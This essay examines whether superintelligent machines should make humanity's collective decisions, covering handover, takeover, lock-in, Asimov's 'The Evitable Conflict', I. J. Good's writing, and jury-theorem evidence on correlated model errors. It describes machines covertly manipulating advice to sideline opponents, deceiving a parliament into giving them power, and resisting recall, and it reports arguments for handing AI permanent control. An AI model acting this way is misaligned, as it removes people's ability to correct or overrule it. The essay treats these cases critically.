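# Should superintelligent machines make humanity's collective decisions?

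## What it means to let machines decide for everyone

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from proving theorems to planning a war. A collective decision, such as passing a law, setting a budget or going to war, binds everyone in a group, including the members who disagree with it. Some writers argue that if machines become much better than people at making these decisions, people should let the machines make them. Others answer that this would be a disaster even if the machines governed kindly and well.

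As of December 2026, no public AI system fits the definition of superintelligence. The strongest systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. They are less reliable at long, open-ended work with no checkable answer, which includes much of governing.

A very capable system can pursue the wrong goals, so intelligence is only part of what matters. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend or value. Even enthusiasts for machine government insist on it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, one of the fuller defences of the idea, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants strong evidence that the systems have no hidden schemes before anyone gives them power. So the interesting disagreement is mostly about what to do with a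 superintelligence that is aligned, or that people believe is aligned.

That disagreement is about individual and collective agency. Individual agency is a person's ability to set and pursue aims in their own life, such as by changing jobs, learning the cello or leaving a church. Collective agency is a people's ability to set and change the direction of its shared future. A subject of an easygoing monarch may have plenty of individual agency but no share in collective agency. Members of a commune that votes on everything may share in collective agency but have little individual agency.

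### Four roles, and one budget

"Letting AI decide" can mean very different things. Take a national budget, which sets what a government will tax, borrow and spend over the coming year.

The machine might only advise. For example, a finance minister could ask how hospital waiting times would change if fuel duty rose by a tenth and the money went to nurses, and the machine would return an estimate. Ministers would still write the budget, and the legislature would still vote on it. If the forecasts proved inaccurate, the ministry could ignore them the next year or buy a different machine.

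A machine could also draft an entire bill, with thousands of lines that all have to add up, for legislators to amend and vote on. In practice, whoever writes the first version of a long document settles most of what is in it, because every amendment unbalances some other line and few legislators have time to redo the sums. The legislature can therefore lose power while formally keeping all of its authority. How much it loses depends on how often it changes the draft and whether it still employs anyone who could write a rival one.

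In the next arrangement the machine decides, subject to recall. Its budget takes effect without a vote, but people keep the right to overturn it or to end the whole scheme. Legislatures already delegate some decisions this way. Many let a central bank set interest rates but can change the law that gives the bank its powers. Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to AI with representative democracy, where voters hand power to politicians, and the comparison works as long as another election is coming. A delegation is revocable if people can take it back in practice, not just in law. Taking back control of the budget would require officials who still know how to build one, payment systems that will run on human orders, a public that understands the state's finances well enough to notice trouble, and a machine that does not resist.

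Finally, the machine's authority to decide may be permanent. A constitution could openly make it so. It could also become permanent with the recall clause still in force, once the last people able to draw up a budget have retired or the machine has become strong enough to defeat any attempt to use the clause. This is usually called lock-in, a state of affairs that those who live in it can no longer change. A country's people might find it hard to tell whether they could still recall their machine until somebody tried.

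### Handover, takeover, and rule by a few

A machine could gain the final say over the budget in more than one way. One is a handover, in which people deliberately give machines the final say over collective decisions. Some authors, including Bentham's Bulldog, call this a "handoff". The belief that people ought to do this has recently been named "handoverism". Williams (2026), a critic of the belief, uses the term in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, written during a public dispute that began in late 2026.

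In a takeover, machines gain the final say against people's will. People have worried about this since at least 1951, when Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should therefore expect them "to take control" at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) lists the remark in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI, as a statement of how quickly machine intelligence might lead to machine takeover.

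The line between a handover and a takeover is less clear than the definitions suggest. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a good handover might happen gradually, with AI systems taking on more decisions because they are better at them, much as each new generation ends up running society without anyone deciding that it should, but concedes that somebody would still have to take certain definite steps, such as giving AI systems control over the legal system. A handover also requires real consent, so if a machine deceived a parliament into voting to give it the final say, that would be a takeover.

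Neither word fits the case in which a few people rule through machines. *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026) opens with a line from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* about people who turned their thinking over to machines in the hope of freedom, but only enabled "other men with machines" to enslave them. *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (Tagiew, 2020), a feasibility study of automated government, makes a similar point. Algorithms have no goals until engineers put some in, and those goals come from the dictator in a dictatorship and from the people in an ideal democracy. Real states fall in between, and Tagiew leaves open whether engineers there would displace today's economic elites, take orders from them, or merge with them.

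Suppose a company's machine sets the national budget, and the company's directors can rewrite its instructions over a weekend. The directors still control the budget, though this may feel exactly like machine rule to an ordinary citizen, who has no vote and no minister to complain to. The remedy is the one people have always had against oligarchs, which is to take away their power. If nobody can redirect the machine, that remedy is gone. So one way to distinguish the cases is to ask who could change next year's budget if they wanted to.

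When people hand collective decisions to a machine, someone has to write its instructions. A small group that managed to do so in private could shape every later budget, even long after its members had died.

### Where the idea came from

Isaac Asimov worked through much of this in "The Evitable Conflict", a short story published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950. In the story, set in 2052, four enormous computers called the Machines direct the economies of Earth's four regions, and war, famine and unemployment have ended. The Machines obey Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. People follow the Machines' directions voluntarily, because the directions work.

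Then small things go wrong. A steel company overproduces by twenty thousand tons, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, visits the four regional chiefs. The chief in Shanghai admits he has little to do, since the Machine does all the work. The chief of the tropics calls it a labour-saving device that his people could manage without. The European finds it restful to be told what is best. The northerner, the only one with technical training, thinks of it as a tool that frees people to ask better questions. In the terms of the budget example, they disagree about the machine's role.

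Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a club of powerful men who resent taking direction, and he plans to outlaw it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him he is wrong. She believes the Machines have extended the First Law to cover humanity as a whole and concluded that losing the Machines would do humanity the most harm, so they are easing their opponents out of positions where they could cause trouble. One man loses his factory, another his engineering post. Disobeying does not help, because the Machines learn how far each executive tends to stray from their advice and skew the advice to compensate. No one can check the circuits either, because engineers used each machine to design a more complicated one, ten times over, until no human could follow the design. If Calvin is right, the Machines, which officially only advise, have permanently taken over humanity's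 decisions without anyone choosing to let them.

Asimov did not settle whether this is a happy ending. Byerley calls it horrible, and Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful. She argues that humanity never had a say in its future because it was always at the mercy of economics, climate and war, and that now at least something understands those forces. Bentham's Bulldog uses their exchange as the epigraph to the case for handoff.

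I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, meant his version as a forecast. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected machines to transform science and then, if people gave them the right motives, to make "useful political and economic suggestions". These would be needed because the machines would have caused overpopulation by curing disease and unemployment by designing efficient robots. He thought there should eventually be a single machine oracle under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If the first two were American and Russian, they could hold a summit by satellite and would presumably decide to merge. He called this "a possible route to world government" and guessed that it would all happen in 1978. Good was partly joking, but he goes from suggestions to world government in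 about a page, and he does not discuss what the United Nations should do if it disagreed with its oracle.

Three years later Good published the paper that people still cite, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which is close to what people now mean by superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could design a still better one, and so on, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would need to make.

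Good welcomed the prospect, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That is an odd sort of control, since people would keep it by following instructions from the machine they were trying to restrain. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later objected in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that a machine of the kind Good described would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

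Academic writers approached the subject by studying software that was already in use. Tagiew credits the sociologist A. Aneesh with introducing the word "algocracy", rule by algorithms, in 2006. Aneesh had studied programmers in India who worked for American firms, and wanted a name for the way software organised their labour. Software can prevent a forbidden action by leaving it off the screen, whereas a bureaucracy gives people rules and punishes those who break them. The philosopher John Danaher brought the word into political theory in 2016, in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He feared that officials would come to rely on systems too complex for people to follow, and that citizens would then lose the chance to take part in, or even understand, the decisions that bind them. This would damage the legitimacy of those decisions. Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others, as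 distinct from being good at making them.

None of that requires a superintelligence. Tagiew excludes general AI and considers what narrower systems could do for rent law, government auctions and research funding. The idea had support well before the current generation of AI. In a 2019 poll that Tagiew cites, 25% of European citizens favoured letting algorithms run their countries. Support was highest in the Netherlands, at 45%, although an algorithm for predicting welfare fraud set off a public protest there the same year.

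### What it would mean to lose control of the future

Critics of handover often say that humanity would lose control of its destiny. A workable definition is that people have lost control of their destiny when they can no longer change the direction of their shared future, even if they are safe and comfortable.

The definition concerns what would happen if people changed their minds. Imagine that a machine has set the budget for thirty years, that it has always put medicine ahead of space travel, and that nearly everyone has been content with this. Now most people come to want the opposite, after long and well-informed discussion. If the budget changes because they want it to, then they had control all along and simply had no reason to use it. If the machine carries on because it knows better, then they do not have control, and they did not have it during the thirty contented years either.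 (If the machine gives way, but only because it happens to feel generous, the decision was still the machine's.)

Asimov's Calvin would reply that humanity has never passed this test. She has a point, since nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution and people have mostly lived with the results of forces they did not understand. But control comes in degrees, and so does disempowerment, the loss of real influence over outcomes. People have sometimes changed course on purpose, as when they abolished legal slavery and phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A population that had lost control in the sense above could change course only if the machine agreed.

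Losing control is different from extinction, and some of the people building AI draw the distinction themselves. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a machine to rule humanity permanently. He told Teslo that he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was much better than the one he really feared, in which everybody dies. After a handover there might still be billions of people, healthy and rich, choosing their own friends and hobbies. Teslo describes them as "comfortably maintained", and other critics compare them to pets.

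Handing humanity's decisions to machines could be a catastrophe, partly because the change might be permanent. Philosophers who study existential risk, including Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, use "existential catastrophe" for anything that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the most obvious example. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord also counts a world that most people want, if they are mistaken to want it and it locks them into a future much poorer than others they could have had. A handover to machines could therefore qualify even if everyone welcomed it.

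Teslo also cannot see what democracy would mean in such a world, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it, and she has found hardly any satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another. Another problem is that a machine could misjudge what people value. If nobody can overrule it, everyone has to live with even a slight misjudgement, whereas people who can still change direction can recover from a bad choice.

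Bentham's Bulldog accepts much of this description but rejects the verdict. On this view, the best future involves humans "being disempowered in some sense", because they would no longer make most of the high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should instead fear handing power to the wrong machines, such as amoral ones that maximise profit or ones that permanently lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century. The essay proposes to avoid lock-in by building machines that keep revising their own values as they reflect. It is a separate question whether people could also revise those values if they disliked where the reflection had led.

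## The argument that machines should decide

Supporters of handover rarely set out their reasoning in steps, but it depends on four claims:

1. Machines will make better collective decisions than people.
2. People can build machines that use this ability for everyone's good, and can recognise when they have succeeded.
3. Whoever makes a decision best should be the one to make it.
4. Nothing people lose by no longer deciding outweighs the gain.

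If all four are true, people should hand over their collective decisions to machines.

The claim that machines will decide better is an empirical prediction, but evidence can count for or against it only once people agree on what makes a decision better. Whether people can build and recognise trustworthy machines is mostly a technical question. The last two claims are moral. Experiments could show how people feel when they lose control, but not how much that loss should count.

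The argument depends on all of these claims. If machines were honest and kind but no better than a finance ministry at writing budgets, nobody would have a reason to switch. If they were brilliant but served their owners, or if nobody could tell the good ones from the bad ones, switching would be risky. Even proof that machines decide better would not be enough without the moral claims. Denmark's civil servants might run another country's hospitals better than that country does, but few people would conclude that they should. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935 while it was still under American rule, said he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans.

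Hardly anyone believes that the best decider should decide in every case. The rule is more plausible as a presumption that competence is a good reason to give someone a job unless something outweighs it. So the argument also has to show that nothing outweighs the machines' competence. The claim about losses is meant to show this, and would be redundant if the rule had no exceptions.

Even if each of the four claims is fairly likely, the conclusion may not be. Someone who is 80% sure of each claim, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true. The claims may also hold for some decisions but not others. The argument might then justify letting a machine operate flood barriers but not declare war.

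These arguments concern what people should do rather than what they will do. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that people in the AI industry mostly expect machines to take over running society because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it would be good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

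### Virtue, competence and speed

Matthew Adelstein, whose pen name is Bentham's Bulldog, wrote the June 2026 essay in favour of handover while he was a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought. He argues that future machines would have three advantages over people.

One is virtue. Evolution shaped human character without regard for morality, so people are only moderately kind and honest. Engineers can aim for kindness and honesty from the start, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no obvious limit to how kind or honest a machine could be. This is a reasonable argument that very virtuous machines are possible, but it does not show that engineers will succeed in building them. The essay also asserts, without measurements, that AI systems are already nicer and more reflective than people. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would make better decisions than most presidents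 if it were coherent enough to hold the office. One reader replied in the comments at Forethought with an AI-written critique, including the objection that current models flatter their users and have no genuine moral understanding.

Most examples used to argue that machines would decide more competently come from the far future. Somebody will have to divide up the resources of space so that rivals don't waste them in a race to claim them, and stop small groups from acquiring weapons that could destroy whole civilisations. Solving such problems depends on difficult facts as well as values, and a superintelligence should, almost by definition, be better than humans at working out those facts.

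The argument from speed is that some threats may develop faster than any human could respond. This is a good reason to let machines act, but a weaker reason to let them choose the aims. Stock exchanges already use computers to halt trading during a crash, under rules that people wrote in advance. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that people can't write rules for threats they haven't imagined, and that a burst of very rapid technological progress might produce many such threats.

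### The record of moral error

History provides better evidence. Bentham's Bulldog quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who challenges readers to name a society, other than their own, that did not oppress people for their race, sex or religion, start unnecessary wars, or torture criminals and prisoners. It would be very suspicious if the present generation were the first to get morality right. Its worst mistakes may concern things most people have never considered. Nearly all creatures that can suffer are wild animals, and governments ignore their suffering, mainly because hardly anyone has thought about it. In future most minds may be digital, and people could mistreat them on an enormous scale.

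This is a strong argument that people are probably doing something terrible without noticing, but a weaker one for handing decisions to machines. People also abolished judicial torture in most of the world, which they could do because they still had the power to change their laws. Bentham's Bulldog grants that human judgement has improved dramatically, but doubts that it will improve enough before the future is settled.

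Bentham's Bulldog expects that if wise machines only advised and people made the decisions, people would ignore the advice. Many people conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they ought to give most of their money to charity, and then carry on as before. People have also already corrected the errors they did not much mind correcting, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones they refuse to give up. On this view, giving humans a veto over a wiser machine would be like letting a novice veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

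An awkward consequence of the selection effect is that machine rule would make the most difference where most people had heard the machine's advice, understood it and still said no. The chess comparison obscures this because the amateur and Carlsen both want to checkmate the opponent, so the amateur can only be wrong about how to do it. A public that refuses to rearrange nature for the sake of field mice may be mistaken about ethics, or it may not share the machine's aims.

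The case against a veto is also hard to reconcile with the essay's recommendation that an early handover be reversible through some legal process. A right to take back control is a veto over everything at once. Adelstein later discussed with Fin Moorhouse, on Forethought's podcast, whether people should keep such a right or "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors tie him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The four claims do not settle this, because they support machine rule only while they remain true, and the machine that decides best this year might not do so in fifty years. To justify a permanent handover, its supporters would also have to argue that people would use a right to take back control so badly that they are better off without it.

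### Machines that revise their values

Bentham's Bulldog argues by elimination for machines that revise their own values. If the ancient Egyptians had bound every later society to their values, the result would have been dreadful, and the twenty-first century may be no better a place to stop. But values that nobody locks in will drift, and over long periods the ones that survive will tend to be those that spread best, whether or not they are good. So if lock-in is terrible and drift is little better, someone should steer how values change. The essay proposes that machines do this by studying moral arguments and acting on what they conclude.

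If there are moral facts, meaning moral claims that are true whatever anyone thinks of them, the machines should follow them. If there are not, the machines should find a compromise among the views that people would hold after careful reflection. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a parliament in which each moral theory gets seats in proportion to the share of humanity that would end up believing it. If half of humanity would end up believing that the total amount of welfare is what matters, that theory would get half the seats.

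In the comments at Forethought, a reader who had voted for Britain to leave the European Union doubted that any machine could find out what values it was supposed to combine. The reader complained that people keep giving the wrong reasons for that vote, and did not see how even a superintelligence could infer a person's true values from it. A superintelligence could presumably interview everyone, which would help. But it would still have to predict what each person would think after far more reflection than they have ever done, and nobody could check the prediction.

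Another reader pointed out that if human values turn out to be badly wrong, a machine aligned with them would have no reason to act on the moral truth instead. To get the result Bentham's Bulldog wants, engineers would have to align the machine with a request to find out what is right and do it, and people might regret that request when they saw what the machine did.

Bentham's Bulldog replies to this kind of worry that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew more. Someone about to drink a glass of poison has a reason to put it down, even before learning what is in it. The AI-written critique at Forethought gives a good answer. The drinker already wanted to stay alive, so learning about the poison changes only the means to that end. Moral reflection might change what a person ultimately wants, and it is much less clear that people today have reason to serve aims they do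 not yet have.

The essay also offers a compromise in which people would keep complete control of the solar system and machines would direct resources everywhere else. This would remove much of the threat to people's present way of life. It would also leave every existing law, budget and army under human control, so people would hand over almost none of the decisions they make now.

### Guesses about what is at stake

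Bentham's Bulldog ranks three possible futures. In an optimal world, someone directs resources according to the correct values. In a compromise world, someone directs them according to a fair bargain among reasonable values. In an unguided world, nobody directs them according to any particular values, which is roughly how things are today. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise world would have less than 10% of the optimal world's value, and the unguided world less than 10% of the compromise world's. The unguided world would then have less than 1% of the optimal world's value.

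The essay gives reasons to think the gaps are large, but it gives none for these specific figures. Two theories about how many people there should be show how large a gap could be. Totalism holds that a world is better the more total welfare it contains. Critical-level theories hold that an extra life improves the world only if it goes better than some threshold. If the most efficient way to produce welfare is to create vast numbers of lives barely worth living, a totalist's ideal world could be worse than nothing on a critical-level theory. The ideal world on a critical-level theory might achieve only 1% of the value a totalist thinks possible. Acting on the wrong theory could waste nearly all the value that could have been achieved, and philosophers who have spent their careers on the problem still disagree about which theory is right.

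The argument for a gap between the compromise world and the unguided one is rough. Hardly anyone now tries to use resources in the way that would do the most good, so there is little reason to expect people to use galaxies that way. But Bentham's Bulldog only guesses that handover would lead to the optimal world if there are moral facts and to the compromise world if there are not, and that human control would lead to the unguided world.

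The argument that the gain from handover would outweigh the loss depends mostly on these guesses, and the essay's reply to people who object to being disenfranchised relies on the same enormous stakes. Suppose the best future is worth 100 and the unguided future is worth 1. A gamble with a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of nothing is then worth 2, twice as much as leaving people in charge. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend such a gamble, and does not need to while people can wait and collect more evidence. But if waiting were impossible, these figures would favour accepting a 98% chance of losing everything, so they are a poor guide to how careful people should be. If the unguided future were worth 50, the machines would need a better than even chance of success, and the value of self-government could easily be enough to favour keeping people in charge.

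When a reader at Forethought asked how anyone could trust a machine's moral reasoning, the essay's author replied that people should hand over decisions if they have guarantees. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger in Silicon Valley, takes a similar position. Teslo quotes him as preferring to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned, but objects that it is unclear how people could ever establish that.

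The machines also have to stay virtuous after the handover. A reader at Forethought worried that companies and states would control the machines. The author answered that machines they controlled would presumably not be virtuous. The reader pointed out that the owners could build virtuous machines to win the public's trust, wait for the handover and then rewrite them. The author's answer may be true by definition, but it does not help the public, which has to judge the machines before anyone has rewritten them.

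### The comparison with self-driving cars

Many people find the case for handing decisions to machines easiest to accept when they think about cars. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reports that supporters argue people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, they argue, once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

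The case for letting machines decide is a good one for driving. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, reports that 39,254 people died on American roads in 2024, about one for every 84 million miles driven. The early estimate for 2025 is 36,640. Defant compares machines with human drivers, so a machine has to be safer than people but need not be perfect. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that self-driving cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year, and that they are spreading slowly partly because people imagine themselves to be above-average drivers.

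The reasoning works because nearly everyone agrees that good driving means getting there without hurting anyone. Crashes are easy to count and usually happen soon after the mistakes that cause them. There are also enough of them for statisticians to compare human and machine drivers on similar roads. A regulator can order a dangerous model of car off the road, and the passenger still chooses where to go.

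Some collective decisions can be judged by measuring their results. A city could let a machine time the traffic lights or dispatch the ambulances in half its districts and compare the results with the other half after a year. Arandjelovic (2021) points out in *AI, Democracy, and the Importance of Asking the Right Questions* that nobody proposes a popular vote on which drugs doctors may prescribe, although the decision affects everyone. Measurement only partly settles which drugs to approve. Clinical trials can show how many patients recover and how many suffer side effects, but someone still has to decide how many side effects one recovery is worth.

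Setting a national budget is much less like driving. People could score a machine on how well it predicted hospital waiting times, but they could not use any score to determine whether shorter waits are worth more expensive fuel. A country also cannot go through the same year under two different budgets, so it has no control group. Wars are rarer than budgets and differ more from one another, and historians can argue for decades about whether one was worth fighting.

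Even road safety involves a choice of this kind. A speed limit of 20 miles an hour on every road would save many lives, yet governments allow people to drive much faster because people also want to get places quickly. Crash statistics can show roughly how many more people die under a higher limit. Whether quicker journeys justify those deaths is a question about values, and a machine's ability to drive without crashing would not answer it.

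Arandjelovic, a computer scientist, has such a low opinion of voters that he wants to replace democracy with a mixture of elected and unelected bodies. He accepts that AI already surpasses people in many specialist fields. Yet he rejects letting a non-sentient AI make laws, because he thinks political decisions always involve value judgements that nobody can reduce to formal rules. He cites Arrow's theorem in support, a result in economics showing that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

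This goes too far. Arrow's theorem is just as much of a problem for parliaments, and language models now discuss value judgements at length although nobody has reduced those judgements to formal rules. A better objection is that, without an agreed measure, nobody can demonstrate that a machine's value judgements are better than a parliament's. Still, Arandjelovic's position is consistent, and it shows that someone can have a very low opinion of voters without concluding that machines should rule.

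Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also distinguished between kinds of decision. Mills quotes him as wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but also as expecting many cases in which people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. He reacted angrily to the article. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes him denying that people should surrender their free will to AI and insisting that legitimate democratic processes should govern it. But "life-critical" is a broader category than it sounds, because it covers going to war as well as steering around a pedestrian.

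The decisions that Bentham's Bulldog most wants machines to make are among the least like driving. People have no agreed goal for judging whether to fill a galaxy with barely happy minds, or whether to remake nature so that animals suffer less. The essay proposes that a machine first prove itself on smaller jobs, such as running a company. Years of success at such jobs would be good evidence that the machine was competent and some evidence that it was honest, but very little evidence that it was right about population ethics.

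## Whether greater intelligence makes better collective decisions

The claim that machines will make better collective decisions covers three abilities. The first is predicting consequences, such as how much a new ambulance station would cut response times. The second is finding out what people want, such as whether patients would prefer a shorter wait or a hospital nearer home. The third is weighing conflicting values, for example when paying for shorter hospital waits would make fuel more expensive for people who drive to work. A machine might be excellent at predicting consequences but no better than people at weighing the interests of patients against those of drivers.

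Intelligence helps most obviously with prediction. Even there, one brilliant decider does not automatically beat a large number of mediocre ones.

### Condorcet's crowd

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that their errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong tells you nothing about the others. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

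Suppose voters must decide whether a flood barrier would save more money than it costs, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority of three voters is right about 57% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, an average of about 551 will be right, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than 30 or 40. A majority needs only 501, so it is right about 99.9% of the time. A machine that is right 95% of the time is far more accurate than any single voter, but it is wrong once in twenty decisions, while the majority of 1,001 is wrong less than once in a thousand.

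Now suppose that one time in ten something misleads all the voters at once, such as a faulty map of the flood plain printed in every newspaper, and each voter's chance of being right falls to 45%. The majority is almost always wrong in those cases, so its overall accuracy drops to about 90%, which is lower than the machine's.

The average voter has hardly changed, going from 55% to 54%. If 1,001 voters were each right 54% of the time and still erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Nearly all the damage comes from people going wrong together, and extra voters can't repair it, because a million readers of the faulty map would be wrong too. With these numbers, the machine comes out ahead once the chance of a shared error exceeds about one in twenty. (This assumes that the machine's 95% already allows for the times when the map fools the machine as well.)

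A secret ballot stops real voters from copying one another, but Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the voters' errors will still be correlated if they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. The two philosophers prefer a revised theorem, in which bigger groups still do better, but the accuracy of a majority vote in a huge group approaches a limit equal to the chance that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the chance that they point neither way. In the flood example, that limit is 90%.

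People can also combine their votes with the machine's. If all their errors are independent, the most accurate rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that it is right. A machine that is right 95% of the time then counts for about as much as fifteen people who are each right 55% of the time, so the crowd should overrule it when the voters who disagree with it outnumber those who agree by more than that. Equal votes can be much less accurate. If the machine and two people who are each right 60% of the time decided by simple majority, they would be right only 82% of the time, compared with 95% for the machine alone.

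### A thousand copies of one model

A government wary of relying on one machine might consult a thousand. If all of them were copies of one model and had the same evidence, this would be rather like asking one person a thousand times. In general, if *n* voters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes. When *r* is positive, that number never exceeds 1/*r*, however large the panel. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a correlation of only 0.1, at which a thousand voters provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

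Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. With independent errors, the panel would have scored about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

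Kohli estimates that panels of people doing the same task are worth four to six independent votes. The comparison is biased in people's favor because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but other studies support the finding about models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so voting could not separate the correct answer from the shared mistake. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three AI trading signals had an error correlation of 0.96 and were worth 1.03 independent votes.

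Stronger models will make fewer mistakes, and engineers may learn to build models that fail in different ways. Until then, agreement among machines is weaker evidence than it looks. Governments also learn from one another. When two hundred of them decide separately, some usually get a given question right and the rest can copy them. If similar models advised them all badly on how to regulate banks, they might have no better example to copy.

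### Does diversity beat ability?

Voting only selects among options that somebody has already thought of. Lu Hong and Scott Page, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), argued that diversity also helps groups find good options. They had computer programs search for the best of 2,000 options arranged in a circle, each with a random value. Each program used three step sizes between 1 and 20, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. Ten programs picked at random did better as a team than the ten best programs. The usual explanation is that the best programs search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places, whereas a random team usually has a member who can keep going.

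Hong and Page also offered a theorem. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, illustrates it with a small example, adapted here to budgets. Draft budgets A, B, C and D are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Ann can turn A into B and C into D, but she can't see how to improve B. Bob can only turn B into C, and Cat can only turn A into B. If each starts from a random draft, Ann's results are worth 0.75 on average and the others' about 0.69, so Ann is the best of the three. But if she starts from A, she gets stuck at B, and so would a hundred copies of her. Bob can turn B into C, which Ann can then turn into D.

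In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two options can have the same value, because the group may then get stuck between them. The corrected theorem rules out such ties and assumes that everyone sometimes fails alone, that somebody can always improve on any option except the best, and that extra copies of a person add nothing. These assumptions almost immediately imply that a group containing everyone beats any number of copies of its best member. Thompson also reran the computer experiment and found that teams chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random team. She attributed the original result to the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

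Romaniega adds that real copies of a clever person would not be useless. A hundred Einsteins could divide up a problem, and so could a hundred copies of an AI model, though dividing the work wouldn't help with a mistake they were all prone to make. But Romaniega goes too far in claiming that a group in this example can't outperform the best solver without including her. Bob and Cat never turn another draft into D, but together they average about 0.81, compared with Ann's 0.75. So weaker members together can sometimes beat the best one, though the theorem doesn't establish how often this happens outside such examples. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of Hong and Page's work, reaches a similar conclusion about their computer models.

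This matters for democracy because Hélène Landemore (2012) relied on Hong and Page in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*. She argues that a group's intelligence depends on its members' ability and on how differently they think, and that the differences matter more when people solve problems by discussion. The simplest way to get a wide range of perspectives is to include more people, even if this lowers average ability. Landemore therefore proposes that "numbers trump ability" and suggests choosing representatives by lottery. She illustrates the idea with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's doubts start a discussion and the others gradually notice flaws in the case against the defendant.

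Her argument is also a reply to epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. She thinks that even if some citizens know much more than others, the whole group will usually know more than any subgroup someone could pick in advance. She admits that majority rule makes things worse when citizens share false beliefs, but thinks this is unlikely in a free society where people argue with one another.

Romaniega's most damaging objection is that Hong and Page's problem solvers all agree on how good each option is. With enough of them, the group always finds the best option and accepts it unanimously. No parliament is like that, mostly because its members want different things. The objection doesn't affect Landemore's historical evidence that democracies avoid famines and rarely fight one another. That evidence is a good reason to prefer democracy to rule by a few people, but it doesn't compare democracy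 with rule by a machine.

When Landemore compares a group with some of its own members, the group has every perspective that those members have. A superintelligence wouldn't be part of the public, and it might have perspectives that no human has. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that her argument assumes minds of broadly the same kind and doesn't address what happens if one is very different.

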